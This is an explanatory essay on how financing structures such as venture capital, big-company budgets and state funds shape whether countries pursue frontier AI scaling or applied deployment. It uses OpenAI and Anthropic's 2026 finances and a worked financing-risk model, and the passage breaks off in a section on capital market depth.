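# How financing structures shape which AI development paths a country takes

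## Where AI money comes from and the two kinds of work it pays for

An AI laboratory is a company, or a unit inside a larger one, that trains large AI models and offers their use to others. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using very large amounts of data, and it runs on thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Answering users' requests with the finished model, called inference, takes the same kind of chips. Both are expensive, and a laboratory can spend far more than it earns. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reported from audited accounts that OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and had costs of about $34 billion.

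A country's financing structure is the mix of sources that pay for its AI work, together with the terms attached to the money. Its development path is how it divides its AI effort between making more capable models and applying existing ones. One explanation for why countries take different paths is that they finance AI differently. Funders who can wait for years and absorb heavy losses suit a laboratory that wants to build the best model in the world, while funders who need early results push a laboratory toward products. Other explanations emphasize chip supply, talent or government policy. The question also matters for safety, because the country that pays for the largest attempts at new capabilities is a plausible place for the first dangerous one to appear.

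### The forms of finance

Equity is money paid for a share of ownership. If the company fails, shareholders lose what they put in, and lenders and suppliers have first claim on whatever is left. The company never has to repay shareholders, who get their money out by selling their shares, either to a buyer of the whole company or on a stock exchange. Venture capital is equity in young companies, usually bought in several rounds. A venture fund typically promises to return money to its own backers in about ten years, so it has a deadline even when the laboratory it funds does not.

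Shares normally carry votes, and large investors in private companies also bargain for board seats and vetoes, but there are exceptions at the top of the AI industry. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to offer its shares to the public, describes a class of stock that has no vote except where the law requires it and is held mainly by "strategic business partners". Amazon is an investor of this kind. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* quotes Amazon's description of its holding as nonvoting preferred stock.

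A borrower must repay debt on a fixed date whether or not the project works. The lender loses money only if the borrower cannot pay, and even then it can often claim buildings or equipment. Lenders do not vote, but they write conditions into the loan. Because a lender earns only interest however well a project does, it has little reason to back one that will probably fail but might change the world. A data centre with a reliable tenant suits lenders much better. Convertible notes begin as loans and can turn into shares, and they can make a company's accounts hard to read. Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and $21.9 billion of it was a paper charge on such notes and similar instruments, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies.

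Long contracts to rent computing bind a laboratory in much the same way as loans. Sacra puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, half of it due before 2031. The company owed $69.8 billion of that within twelve months of September 2026 and had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points to the mismatch between these commitments and the company's customers, who can leave whenever they like.

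Retained profit is profit that a company keeps instead of paying out to its shareholders. The company's managers decide how to spend it, and no new party gains a say. There is no repayment date, and the existing shareholders bear any loss. Google can fund its laboratory, Google DeepMind, this way, and Meta can do the same for its own.

A grant is money that the recipient does not repay. The giver, usually a government or a foundation, bears the whole loss and owns nothing afterwards. The giver influences the work by deciding what the money is for, which milestones the recipient must reach, and whether there will be another grant.

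State equity makes the public an owner. Taxpayers bear any losses, and the money can stay invested for as long as politics allows. Public ownership does not determine the terms of the investment, because the state may act as a passive shareholder or steer the company. The best-known case in AI is China's government guidance funds, which invest public money in chosen sectors, usually through other funds. Sovereign wealth funds also make state equity investments. According to Sacra, Singapore's GIC and Temasek, Abu Dhabi's MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority have all joined Anthropic's funding rounds alongside ordinary venture firms.

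### Three structures compared

These forms of finance tend to combine into three structures. In the venture structure, outside investors buy equity in an independent laboratory. In the large-company structure, a technology company pays for AI from its profits and borrowing. In the state-directed structure, public bodies supply or steer money toward goals the government has set. The table gives the typical terms of each.

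| | Venture | Large-company | State-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | About ten years for the fund, but only one to two years between rounds | No fixed date; as long as the main business stays healthy and its managers stay convinced | The length of a plan or a fund's mandate; can be long, and can change with politics |
| Tolerance of loss | Very high for any one company, because a single great success pays for many failures | High while losses are small beside the parent's profits | High for an approved goal; low where officials answer personally for lost public money |
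| Measure of success | Growth, then a higher valuation at the next round, then a sale or listing | Profit for the parent, including sales of cloud computing and protection of older products | Policy goals such as domestic supply, jobs, industrial use or national standing |
| Control | Founders and investors, by contract and by vote | The parent's managers | Ministries, local governments and state funds, through ownership, conditions and approvals |

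Real laboratories combine different types of financing. OpenAI raises money in venture rounds, but Amazon, the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank led its $122 billion round in March 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), reports that Microsoft invested over $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023. OpenAI in turn paid Microsoft $17.2 billion for services in 2025, more than OpenAI's entire revenue that year. OpenAI is therefore partly a venture-backed company and partly an outlying part of Microsoft's cloud business.

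Anthropic's place in the table has changed over time. A $124 million round in 2021, led by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, paid for its first research. Venture firms, sovereign funds, Amazon and Google invested later, and in November 2026 the company was preparing to list on Nasdaq. It makes more sense to classify a laboratory by the funding terms that bind it at a given time than to assign it permanently to one column.

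### Frontier scaling bets and applied deployment

A frontier scaling bet is large spending on research and training, made before any matching revenue, to build a model more capable than any that exists. This excludes spending on customer service, training runs that a client has already paid for, and training runs that aim to catch up with the leader, however costly.

Applied deployment is spending to put AI capabilities that exist or nearly exist into products, firms, machines and public services. It includes the computing that serves a chatbot's users, a hospital's work to fit a model into its records system, and a factory's purchase of robots.

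Two measures help separate the two kinds of work in a company's accounts. The first is the share of computing that goes to research and training rather than inference, and the second is how far spending exceeds revenue.

OpenAI is the best-documented laboratory on the first measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, drew on press reports to put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research computing and $1.8 billion for inference, which makes research and training about 70 per cent of the total. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a roughly even split. OpenAI's audited accounts imply a somewhat higher share for research and training. Of its payments to Microsoft that year, $10.59 billion fell under research and development and $6.05 billion under the cost of revenue, a ratio of 64 to 36. Zitron reads the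 larger sum as mostly the cost of training, which is plausible, though the accounts do not itemise it. A fair estimate of the research and training share for 2025 is between half and two thirds.

Little research spending pays for the training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research spending in 2024 went to experiments and other research. The reported cost of training one model therefore leaves out most of what a developer spends on research.

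Figures for three other companies show how the measures can mislead. Epoch AI took Anthropic's figures from press reports and calls them somewhat speculative. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese laboratories, come from documents they published when they listed in January 2026. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

| | Revenue | Research and training computing | Inference computing | Research and training share of computing | Research and training computing as a multiple of revenue |
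|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5bn | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% | 0.9 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53m | $142m | $38m | 79% | 2.7 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27m | $183m | $9m | 95% | 6.8 |

Anthropic is taking a bigger gamble than Z.ai, although both measures rank Z.ai as the boldest company and Anthropic as the most cautious. Z.ai used nearly all its computing for research because it had few customers to serve, but it spent a tiny amount compared with the leaders. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI, which works at the edge of what models can do, spends about ten times as much on computing as the two Chinese companies, in part because it has to try many research directions to learn which ones work. A company that follows can skip many of those experiments. Identifying a frontier scaling bet therefore requires knowing not only the accounting ratios but also how much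 the company spends and whether its planned model is meant to surpass the best one available or to approach it.

OpenAI is spending ahead of its revenue and plans to continue through the end of the decade. Epoch AI reports that the company committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026 and expected revenue of roughly $36 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cites a Financial Times report on a July company presentation that projected $856 billion in spending on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 and a cumulative cash shortfall of $278 billion. The projected shortfall had shrunk by about $27 billion since May, even though planned spending was well above February's $600 billion target. Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the construction, which keeps the cost out of OpenAI's own cash flow.

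The order looks reversed at Anthropic. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, research included. But the company has committed to $895 billion of future computing and leases, and has only $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract. The bet is now in these commitments rather than in current spending, so this year's profit or loss doesn't show it.

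Outsiders can barely apply the measures to laboratories inside large companies. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that Google and Meta do not publish the revenues and profits of their AI research units. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that it cannot cleanly separate Google DeepMind's frontier work from its support for Google's ordinary business. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the laboratory had computing power equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a standard unit for comparing AI hardware.

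### Hard cases, and how deployment pays for the frontier

OpenAI spends very heavily both on training frontier models and on running a chatbot with around a billion users, so the two categories are useful for classifying its spending but not the company as a whole. A harder problem is that the boundary between them can move. A laboratory that controls its rented chips can shift them from serving users to research when it wants to, so a large inference fleet is also a reserve for training. But the laboratory may have no power to redirect computing that a cloud partner runs to resell its models.

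A company that builds warehouse robots and trains its own control software is harder to classify. It may use most of its computing for training and lose money for years before it sells many machines, so it passes both accounting tests. But its goal is a robot that picks up boxes reliably, and it may well start from a model that somebody else trained. This is applied deployment with a long wait for revenue. If the same company set out to train a general model for physical work that was better than any in existence, it would be making a frontier scaling bet, and its accountants would record the cost on the same lines. To tell the two projects apart, an investor or official has to ask whether the company is trying to beat the best existing models.

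The remaining case is a laboratory that pays for its next training run with product revenue. This is still a frontier scaling bet, because the new model has no customers, and therefore no matching revenue, while it is in training. Income from the previous model may cover the bill, but that money is lost if the new model disappoints. Because the funding comes from customers, no outside investor has to approve the project.

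Deployment can cover that cost only with the revenue left after serving users and selling the products. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue exceeded its cost of revenue by $5.57 billion, but it spent $5.73 billion on sales and marketing. In 2024, the figures were $1.05 billion and $1.11 billion. The products roughly paid for themselves in both years but contributed nothing to research and development, so investors funded that spending, which grew from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion. This is a strict way to count, because marketing also brings in customers who pay in later years, but it shows how little a billion users can contribute when each one is costly to serve.

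Anthropic was in a similar position in 2025, when it had about $1.8 billion left after inference costs but spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training. In the first nine months of 2026 its revenue rose to $33.2 billion. After paying for all its computing, including training, it had an operating loss of only $1.26 billion, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion over its life and still held $131 billion, so most of its investors' money had not been spent on training. In effect, that money now backs the company's contracts for future computing. Anthropic is still close to break-even. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that it had slipped back to an operating loss after the second quarter, and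 Anthropic itself attributed its lower margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

A country can follow both paths, and each can support the other. A successful product can finance the next model, and the next model often keeps the product selling, because business customers move work between suppliers as new releases overtake old ones. But the paths compete when chips or cash are short. The link between them is also weaker for the many firms that apply AI but never train a large model, because their profits go back into banking or machine tools and only the fees they pay for a model reach a laboratory.

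### National totals and what they leave out

Comparisons between countries usually use private investment. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics, put private investment in AI companies in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. The American figure is nearly twelve times the Chinese one.

Those numbers quickly became outdated. In 2026, OpenAI's March funding round and Anthropic's February and May rounds together raised $217 billion, about twice the American total for all of 2024. Two companies can now determine a country's annual figure. These figures also assign investment to the recipient company's country, regardless of where the investor is based, so when Singapore's GIC buys Anthropic shares, the purchase counts as American investment.

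The largest omission from the private investment total is what established companies spend internally. When Google buys chips for its own laboratory, no investor buys a stake. The same is true of Alibaba and Tencent in China. National accounts do not list this spending separately, because statisticians record AI within wider categories such as software and computer equipment. Carpinelli and colleagues show that American investment in information technology grew at annual rates of 36, 20 and 5 per cent in the first three quarters of 2025, but that category includes ordinary office computers. Much of the hardware is also imported, so part of the spending supports production in Asia. Adding company spending to the private investment total can also count the same money twice, for example if Microsoft buys shares in OpenAI and OpenAI uses the cash to rent Microsoft's data centres.

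State money is the other large gap, and it matters most for China, where guidance funds, local governments and state banks all finance AI. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a comparison of AI policy in the United States, China and France, found that English-language evidence on Chinese finance is uneven. Private investment also excludes money raised on stock exchanges, such as through the listings of MiniMax and Z.ai. It would exclude the $56 billion to $63 billion that Anthropic sought from new shares at the price range it gave in November 2026.

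Including the omitted state funds would narrow the gap between the United States and China, while including American technology companies' internal spending could widen it again. The twelve-to-one ratio is reasonable evidence about venture finance in 2024, but it is a weak measure of how much each country spends on AI, and it does not measure how either country divides that spending between developing new capabilities and using AI.

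## Venture capital and the risk that the next round fails

Most venture investments lose money. Hall and Woodward found that about half of a sample of venture-backed companies returned nothing to their investors and only 13 per cent went public, while Sahlman found that 85 per cent of venture returns come from about 10 per cent of investments (both cited in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013, *Investment cycles and startup innovation*). A fund can still profit because the most it can lose on a company is what it invested, while the possible gain has no fixed limit. The venture firm Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google in 1999 and sold its stake in 2005 for $4 billion, or 320 times the cost. Sequoia would still have made a profit if 300 other investments of the same size had returned nothing.

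Google was not an obvious investment in 1999, when Yahoo! and AltaVista already dominated web search. A partner at Bessemer Ventures, a well-known venture capital firm, passed up a chance to meet Google's founders. Because it is hard to tell early which startups will succeed, venture investors use staged financing, in which they invest a little, see how the company does, and then decide whether to invest more.

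Suppose a project needs $100 million now and another $100 million in a year, and there is a one-in-five chance that the first year's work will show it to be hopeless. An investor who hands over all $200 million at the start will probably lose the second half too if that happens, because the founders will spend it. An investor who pays in stages can keep the second $100 million. This right to stop, called the abandonment option, saves $100 million one time in five, so it is worth $20 million a year from now, or about $18 million today if the investor requires a 10 per cent return. The option is worth more when the project is more likely to fail and when each round costs more, so it matters most for expensive experiments.

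Staging also creates financing risk, the risk that a sound venture fails because later investors will not fund its next round. A company that raises money every year or two has to find willing investors each time, whatever the state of the markets. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the Sequoia partner Douglas Leone wrote to a colleague that any company without at least a year's cash in the bank was in trouble.

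### A model of financing risk

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) open *Financing Risk and Innovation* with Leone's email, then work out which companies are most exposed to this risk. They assume that all investors are rational and that there is always enough money in total to fund every worthwhile project. In their model, funding dries up only because investors expect other investors to stay away.

The model follows one young company whose income does not yet cover its costs. In each period, the company needs a fixed sum from an investor. A buyer may then appear and negotiate a price for the company, the project may fail for good, or the results may be inconclusive, in which case the company needs the same sum again for another attempt. All investors know whether the funding market is good or bad and how likely it is to change before the next period.

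The table gives the values Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf use for their charts. They chose these values to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| x | Cost of one round | 100 |
| r | Return that investors require per period | 0.1 |
| a | Chance of a sale in each period | 0.5 |
| f | Chance of failure in each period | 0.2 |
| V(1) | Sale price if the market is good next period | 300 |
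| V(0) | Sale price if the market is bad next period | 100 |
| θ | Chance that a good market stays good | 0.8 |
| φ | Chance that a bad market stays bad | 0.8 |

(The paper's prose defines φ as the chance of leaving the bad state, but its matrix and equations use φ as the chance of staying there.)

The sale price depends on the market because market conditions affect each side's bargaining position. In a good market, the company can turn down a low offer and raise another round, and the buyer risks losing it to a competitor. In a bad market, the company will close if the talks fail, so it accepts less. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that a bad market could also hurt a company in other ways, such as by causing nervous employees to leave or customers to delay purchases.

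The project's net present value is the value today of everything it is expected to earn, minus what it is expected to cost. In a good market, the expected sale price is 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 100 = 260. A sale happens half the time, which gives 130, or 118.2 after discounting by one period. Subtracting the cost of the round leaves 18.2. There is also a 0.3 chance that the company needs another attempt and a 0.8 chance that investors will then be willing to pay for one, which adds about 5.1. The total is 23.3. The general formula is:

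Value in a good market = (a[θV(1) + (1 − θ)V(0)] − x(1 + r)) ÷ ((1 + r) − θ(1 − a − f))

With the values in the table this is 20 ÷ 0.86, or 23.3.

In a bad market the expected sale price is 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 100 = 140. Half of that, discounted, is 63.6, well below the round's cost of 100. The chance that the market recovers and the project gets another attempt adds 1.3. The project is now worth −35.1, although its technology, costs and chance of finding a buyer have not changed. An investor who expects others to stay away is therefore right to stay away too, which makes the expectation self-fulfilling.

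If a good market were certain to last, the project would be worth 50. A one-in-five chance of a freeze cuts that value by more than half, even while money is still plentiful. The value reaches zero when θ is 0.6. At that point the expected sale price is 220, and half of that, 110, equals the cost of a round plus the required return. Below 0.6, investors will not fund the project even in a good market, because they think a freeze is too likely.

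For some companies, funding doesn't depend on the market. If only the good-market sale price changes, investors never fund a project whose price is below 250 and always fund one whose price is above about 602. Between those prices, funding depends on the market. This wide range includes many projects that would be worth funding if investors could rely on one another.

Fear of a future freeze can make rational investors abandon a sound project only if it reduces what the project can earn now. In the model, it does this by lowering the sale price. If a freeze meant only that the company would get no second attempt, investors would still fund a first attempt that was worth its cost on its own, and a founder short of money could offer them a larger share of the company until they agreed. Investors in the next period would reason the same way, so the forecast of a freeze would be wrong.

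### Why a larger cheque does not solve the problem

An investor with more money does not protect the company, because everyone, including the buyer negotiating a price, can foresee that the investor would stop funding it in a bad market. Suppose an investor has 200, enough for two rounds, and the market turns bad after the first. The investor has 100 left and a project worth −35.1. The first 100 is gone whatever happens, so the sensible choice is to keep the second.

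A third 100 does not help either. The investor would spend the last 100 only in a good market, when others would have paid anyway. Knowing that, the investor would not spend the second-to-last 100 in a bad market, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. In the model, an investor with any limited sum makes the same decisions as one who can afford only a single round.

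The exception is an investor with enough money to pay for rounds forever. A sum X that earns a return of r produces rX in each period, which covers a round costing x if X is at least x/r. In Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's example, a company needs $5 million per period, so at a rate of 10 per cent an investor must be ready to dedicate $50 million to it.

For a laboratory that needs $20 billion a year from investors, close to what investors paid for OpenAI's research and development in 2025, the threshold is $200 billion. The formula assumes that investors' idle money earns the return they require. If the money sat in safe bonds paying 4 per cent, the investor would need $500 billion. If the annual bill grows at a rate of g, the threshold rises to x/(r − g), and once g reaches r, no sum is enough. OpenAI's research and development spending more than doubled between 2024 and 2025.

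Real investors probably need a much smaller reserve than this to feel safe. The threshold is so high because the model allows a company to keep needing another round forever. If each round has a 0.3 chance of an inconclusive result, only about one project in 400 would have five in a row. An investor with money for five rounds might well ignore the reasoning about the last one and keep funding the company through a bad year. The x/r rule is best read as the reserve that removes the danger completely, and a much smaller one can still make a freeze survivable.

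Investors can also commit in advance by signing a contract to fund the next round. They then can't back out when the market turns bad, and a buyer has to offer the full price of 300. It is hard to write a contract that makes investors pay when the market is bad but lets them stop when the project is hopeless, because a court may be unable to tell the two situations apart and founders usually want to carry on. Some venture contracts release money when a company reaches agreed milestones, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf observe that these contracts rarely cover more than one future round, and that milestones are hard to define for very new work.

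The next table uses their equations to value a promise of two rounds, both for the project above and for one with a failure chance of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

| | Failure chance 0.2, good market | Failure chance 0.2, bad market | Failure chance 0.4, good market | Failure chance 0.4, bad market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round at a time | 23.3 | −35.1 | 19.6 | −36.0 |
| Two rounds promised, with a right to stop if the project fails | 39.5 | 30.0 | 37.1 | 34.1 |
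| Two rounds promised, with no right to stop | 21.3 | 11.8 | 0.8 | −2.3 |

A perfect contract makes both projects worth funding in any market. If investors promise later funding and give up the right to stop, the safer project loses 18.2 in value, the value of the abandonment option in the earlier example. In a good market, that project does slightly better with one round at a time. In a bad market, the promise makes it worth funding. This fits what Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf heard about 2009, when venture funding had dried up and some investors would back a company only if it took enough money for several years.

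That solution doesn't work for the riskier project, whose abandonment option is worth 36.4. Giving up the option wipes out nearly all the project's value in a good market and makes it a losing investment in a bad one. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare a coal power station with a new kind of biofuel refinery. The coal technology is proven, so investors can commit all the money at the start and ignore the markets afterward. The refinery needs a pilot plant and then a demonstration plant, and its developers have to raise more money at each step.

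Most bets on frontier scaling are closer to the refinery. Each round is very expensive, the new AI model may disappoint, and a contract could not easily distinguish a dead end from a method that needs one more training run. Fitting a proven AI model into a hospital's records system is closer to the coal station. If investors start to fear a funding freeze, the financing model implies that money will leave the frontier first, while applied deployment continues with fewer but better-funded companies.

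### Evidence from hot and cold markets

If the theory is right, investors should back stranger projects when money is plentiful, because they can pay for a small experiment and trust that others will fund the next step. More of those projects should fail, but the successes should be larger. If booms simply make investors careless, more projects should fail, but the successes should be no larger.

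Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested this on 12,285 American startups that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2004, following them until the end of 2010 in the commercial database Dow Jones Venture Source. By then, 27 per cent of them had gone bankrupt. The share rises to 55 per cent if it includes companies that were still private more than five years after their last funding round, many of which had probably failed quietly.

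Startups first funded in busy periods for venture capital were more likely to go bankrupt and less likely to list on a stock exchange than those first funded in quiet periods, but they were more likely to become very large successes. Those that did list had higher valuations on the day they listed than companies from quiet periods. Startups from busy periods also filed more patents, even after allowing for how much money they had raised, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

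One possible explanation is that in a boom, skilled investors find excellent companies while inexperienced ones rush in and fund bad ones. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested this by comparing each investor's choices in hot markets with the same investor's choices in cold ones. They found evidence that the mix of investors changes, but also that individual investors change what they fund. The most experienced firms showed the clearest shift toward risky projects.

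Another explanation is that booms happen when there are more exciting things to invest in. But large institutions often decide how much to put into private companies as a whole. When they put in more, venture funds tend to receive more money even if startups have no better ideas than before, and so do buyout funds, which buy established companies largely with borrowed money. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf isolated this part of the rise in venture investment by using the sums that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Their results held, which suggests that the extra money itself changes which startups get funded.

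That conclusion assumes that the optimism that fills buyout funds doesn't also change startups' prospects two years later. If it does, the method overstates the effect of the supply of money. The period also includes the internet boom of the late 1990s, which was unusual in both its failures and its successes. A startup that raises its first round at the peak of a boom will often need its second after the market has fallen. Some of the extra bankruptcies could therefore be sound companies that couldn't raise more money, which would be evidence of financing risk rather than bolder choices.

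Booms also fund bad projects. This evidence shows that a high failure rate alone is a poor measure of how well investors chose, but it does not show that the extra innovation was worth the extra losses. The finding fits the idea that investors put more money into frontier work when markets are hot, but it is weak evidence about the largest laboratories. Among the companies in the sample that went public, the median value just before listing was $151 million, while OpenAI has been seeking money at more than 8,000 times that value.

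### Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both went to investors in the autumn of 2026, with very different results. Anthropic completed its stock market listing on 20 November, raising $91.6 billion from new shares sold to the public and $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026). The total of $117.6 billion, before fees, is more than all private investment in American AI companies in 2024. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reported that the price of $83 a share was above the expected range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. In May, private investors had put in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

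Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing, so Anthropic now has roughly $249 billion. That is more than the $200 billion threshold for a laboratory that needs $20 billion a year, and Anthropic currently needs much less than that from investors. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put the quarter's operating loss at $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic also reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of the year, but Mowshowitz attributed it to another paper charge on the company's convertible notes and reported positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for those six months.

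OpenAI still depends on outside money. Its $122 billion round in March valued it at $852 billion, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). A Financial Times account summarised in Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026) reports that in September the company began seeking another $30 billion, at a price that would value it at $1.4 trillion or more. Demand fell short, so the company lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion and the target to $20 billion at most, then gave investors more time to commit. By early December it had secured about $11 billion. One financial adviser told the newspaper that not a single wealthy client was interested. OpenAI has also postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027.

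The amount raised so far is uncertain. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) relays a mid-November figure of $15 billion from CNBC. Both that figure and the lower one of $11 billion are small beside OpenAI's losses. Qué!'s *El Financial Times enfría la ronda de financiación de OpenAI* (2026) gives the Financial Times's estimate of the third-quarter loss as $13 billion. If OpenAI used cash at that rate, $11 billion would last about eleven weeks. The money may last longer, because losses can include paper charges and shares given to staff, which don't use cash. But somebody still has to cover the $278 billion shortfall that OpenAI projects through 2030.

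Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, links OpenAI's smaller target to a sell-off in AI shares at the end of October, when some investors reduced their commitments. But Anthropic raised its $117.6 billion three weeks later, so investors still had money for AI and were choosing between laboratories, unlike in the model's funding freeze. OpenAI was also still asking for a valuation 47 per cent higher than in March, so it could lower its price and sell a larger share of itself, as a founder can in the model to escape a mild shortage of money. The danger would be much greater if investors refused to invest at any price, or if the struggle to raise money drove away staff and customers.

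### Whether rounds this large are still venture capital

The sums are far beyond what an ordinary venture fund can provide, because funds have limited money and their contracts often cap how much they can put into one company. Investors from the United Arab Emirates and the American investment firm Coatue are leading OpenAI's round, and the company also planned to approach rich families, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), an article on the hedge-fund site HedgeCo.Net. Sources quoted in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) described the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing. The suppliers that bought Anthropic's shares had their own commercial reasons for doing so.

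Late investors also have smaller possible gains. To match Sequoia's 320-fold return on Google, an investor who bought OpenAI shares at $1.25 trillion would need the company to be worth $400 trillion, more than three times the world's annual output. Tripling the money is a more reasonable hope. An investor who can make 320 times the stake breaks even if one investment in 320 succeeds, but one who can only triple it needs one in three to succeed. Late investors therefore cannot accept failure nearly as easily as the funds that backed the same laboratories when they were small. They have to believe that the company will probably succeed, and they have good reason to ask about its revenue.

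The $124 million that funded Anthropic's early research in 2021 was a conventional venture investment. The rounds of 2026 are better described as growth investment, with some supplier finance and state money. Their legal form is still that of venture capital, since investors buy shares. They also leave OpenAI dependent on outside money to survive, like a small startup. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf define an early-stage company by that dependence, whatever its age or size, so OpenAI still qualifies under their definition.

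Anthropic's listing moved it away from staged financing. Its new shareholders paid once and can't easily force it to stop spending, because the founders control just over half of the votes on most matters (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). In the model's terms, the shareholders have funded several rounds in advance and given up the option to abandon the company between them. Anthropic could therefore survive a funding freeze that might ruin a company still raising money one round at a time.

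### How computing contracts remove the option to stop

Anthropic has already promised much of its money to suppliers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports commitments of $900.9 billion from a filing of 10 November, up slightly from the $895 billion disclosed a week earlier. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and a total of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, so payments after the first year average about $117 billion a year. The stated total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

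At the third-quarter rate, a year's revenue would be about $68 billion, a little less than the first year's bill. Anthropic expects to grow, and it has to, because the payments rise steeply after that. If all its customers left, the $249 billion reserve would cover the contracts for about two and a half years, with nothing left for staff or other expenses. The same reserve would cover a $20 billion annual need for about 12 years.

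A venture investor who commits to several rounds gives up the right to stop funding the company, which protects the company if venture funding freezes. A laboratory that signs a long computing contract gives up its own right to stop spending, and receives a supply of chips rather than money. It then has to pay for those chips even if its next model disappoints or investors won't provide more money.

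The formula for the abandonment option gives a rough idea of the cost. If there were a one-in-five chance that Anthropic would want to cancel the coming year's $70.7 billion, the right to do so would be worth about $13 billion. The one-in-five figure comes from the worked example and is not a forecast. The calculation assumes that unwanted computing is worthless. If customers had moved to a rival, the rival would need chips and might take over some of Anthropic's capacity. If demand for AI had fallen everywhere, few companies would want it.

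Buying computing on short terms lowered Anthropic's margin in the third quarter, but it also left the company free to stop buying. Long contracts are safer if demand keeps growing and riskier if it doesn't. A laboratory that can't pay may still get out of its contracts through renegotiation or bankruptcy, in which case its suppliers bear part of the loss. Several of Anthropic's suppliers are now also shareholders, which gives them a reason to be patient.

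The contracts also lower the added cost of trying to build a better model. A laboratory must pay for its chips whether or not it uses them, so a training run adds little cost beyond staff. If demand for its existing models is weak, the laboratory may have more computing power left to train the next one, as long as it can still pay its bills.

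## Capital market depth

Capital market depth is the ability of a country's investors and exchanges to fund very large, risky, long-lived projects and to let earlier investors sell. In November 2026 Anthropic found buyers for $117.6 billion of its shares. Few countries have investors who could buy that much stock in a single company.

A growing laboratory needs late-stage funds, which can put hundreds of millions or billions of dollars into one private company. Much of that money comes from pension schemes and insurers, so laws on what these institutions may own affect how much the funds can invest. Early investors also need someone to buy their stakes, such as another fund, a large company, or the public through a stock exchange. The exchange has to be liquid, meaning that enough shares change hands each day for a big shareholder to sell without driving down the price. A lack of buyers makes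 early funding scarce too, because a venture fund that must return money in ten years will hesitate to back a laboratory whose shares it may never be able to sell.

Capital market depth is different from both national savings and national spending on AI. Households can save a great deal but keep it in bank accounts and government bonds, where it never reaches a risky company. A single rich company or determined ministry can spend heavily on AI in a country with shallow markets, and investors in a country with deep markets may prefer property or oil.

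Economists often measure stock market depth by dividing the value of all listed shares by a country's yearly output. *Financial development and innovation* (Hsu, Tian and Xu, 2014) reports this ratio for 32 economies. Outside the United States, Switzerland had the highest ratio, at 1.77, and Poland the lowest, at 0.14. Yet no Swiss laboratory competes with OpenAI. A small country can have a high ratio and still lack the money for a frontier laboratory, which may need $20 billion a year wherever it is.

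### Why lenders avoid uncertain research

Suppose a research project costs $100 million and has a one-in-ten chance of producing something worth $2 billion. Otherwise, it leaves behind $10 million of second-hand equipment. Its average outcome is worth $209 million, so a shareholder who pays the $100 million for 60 per cent of the company would get back about $125 million on average.

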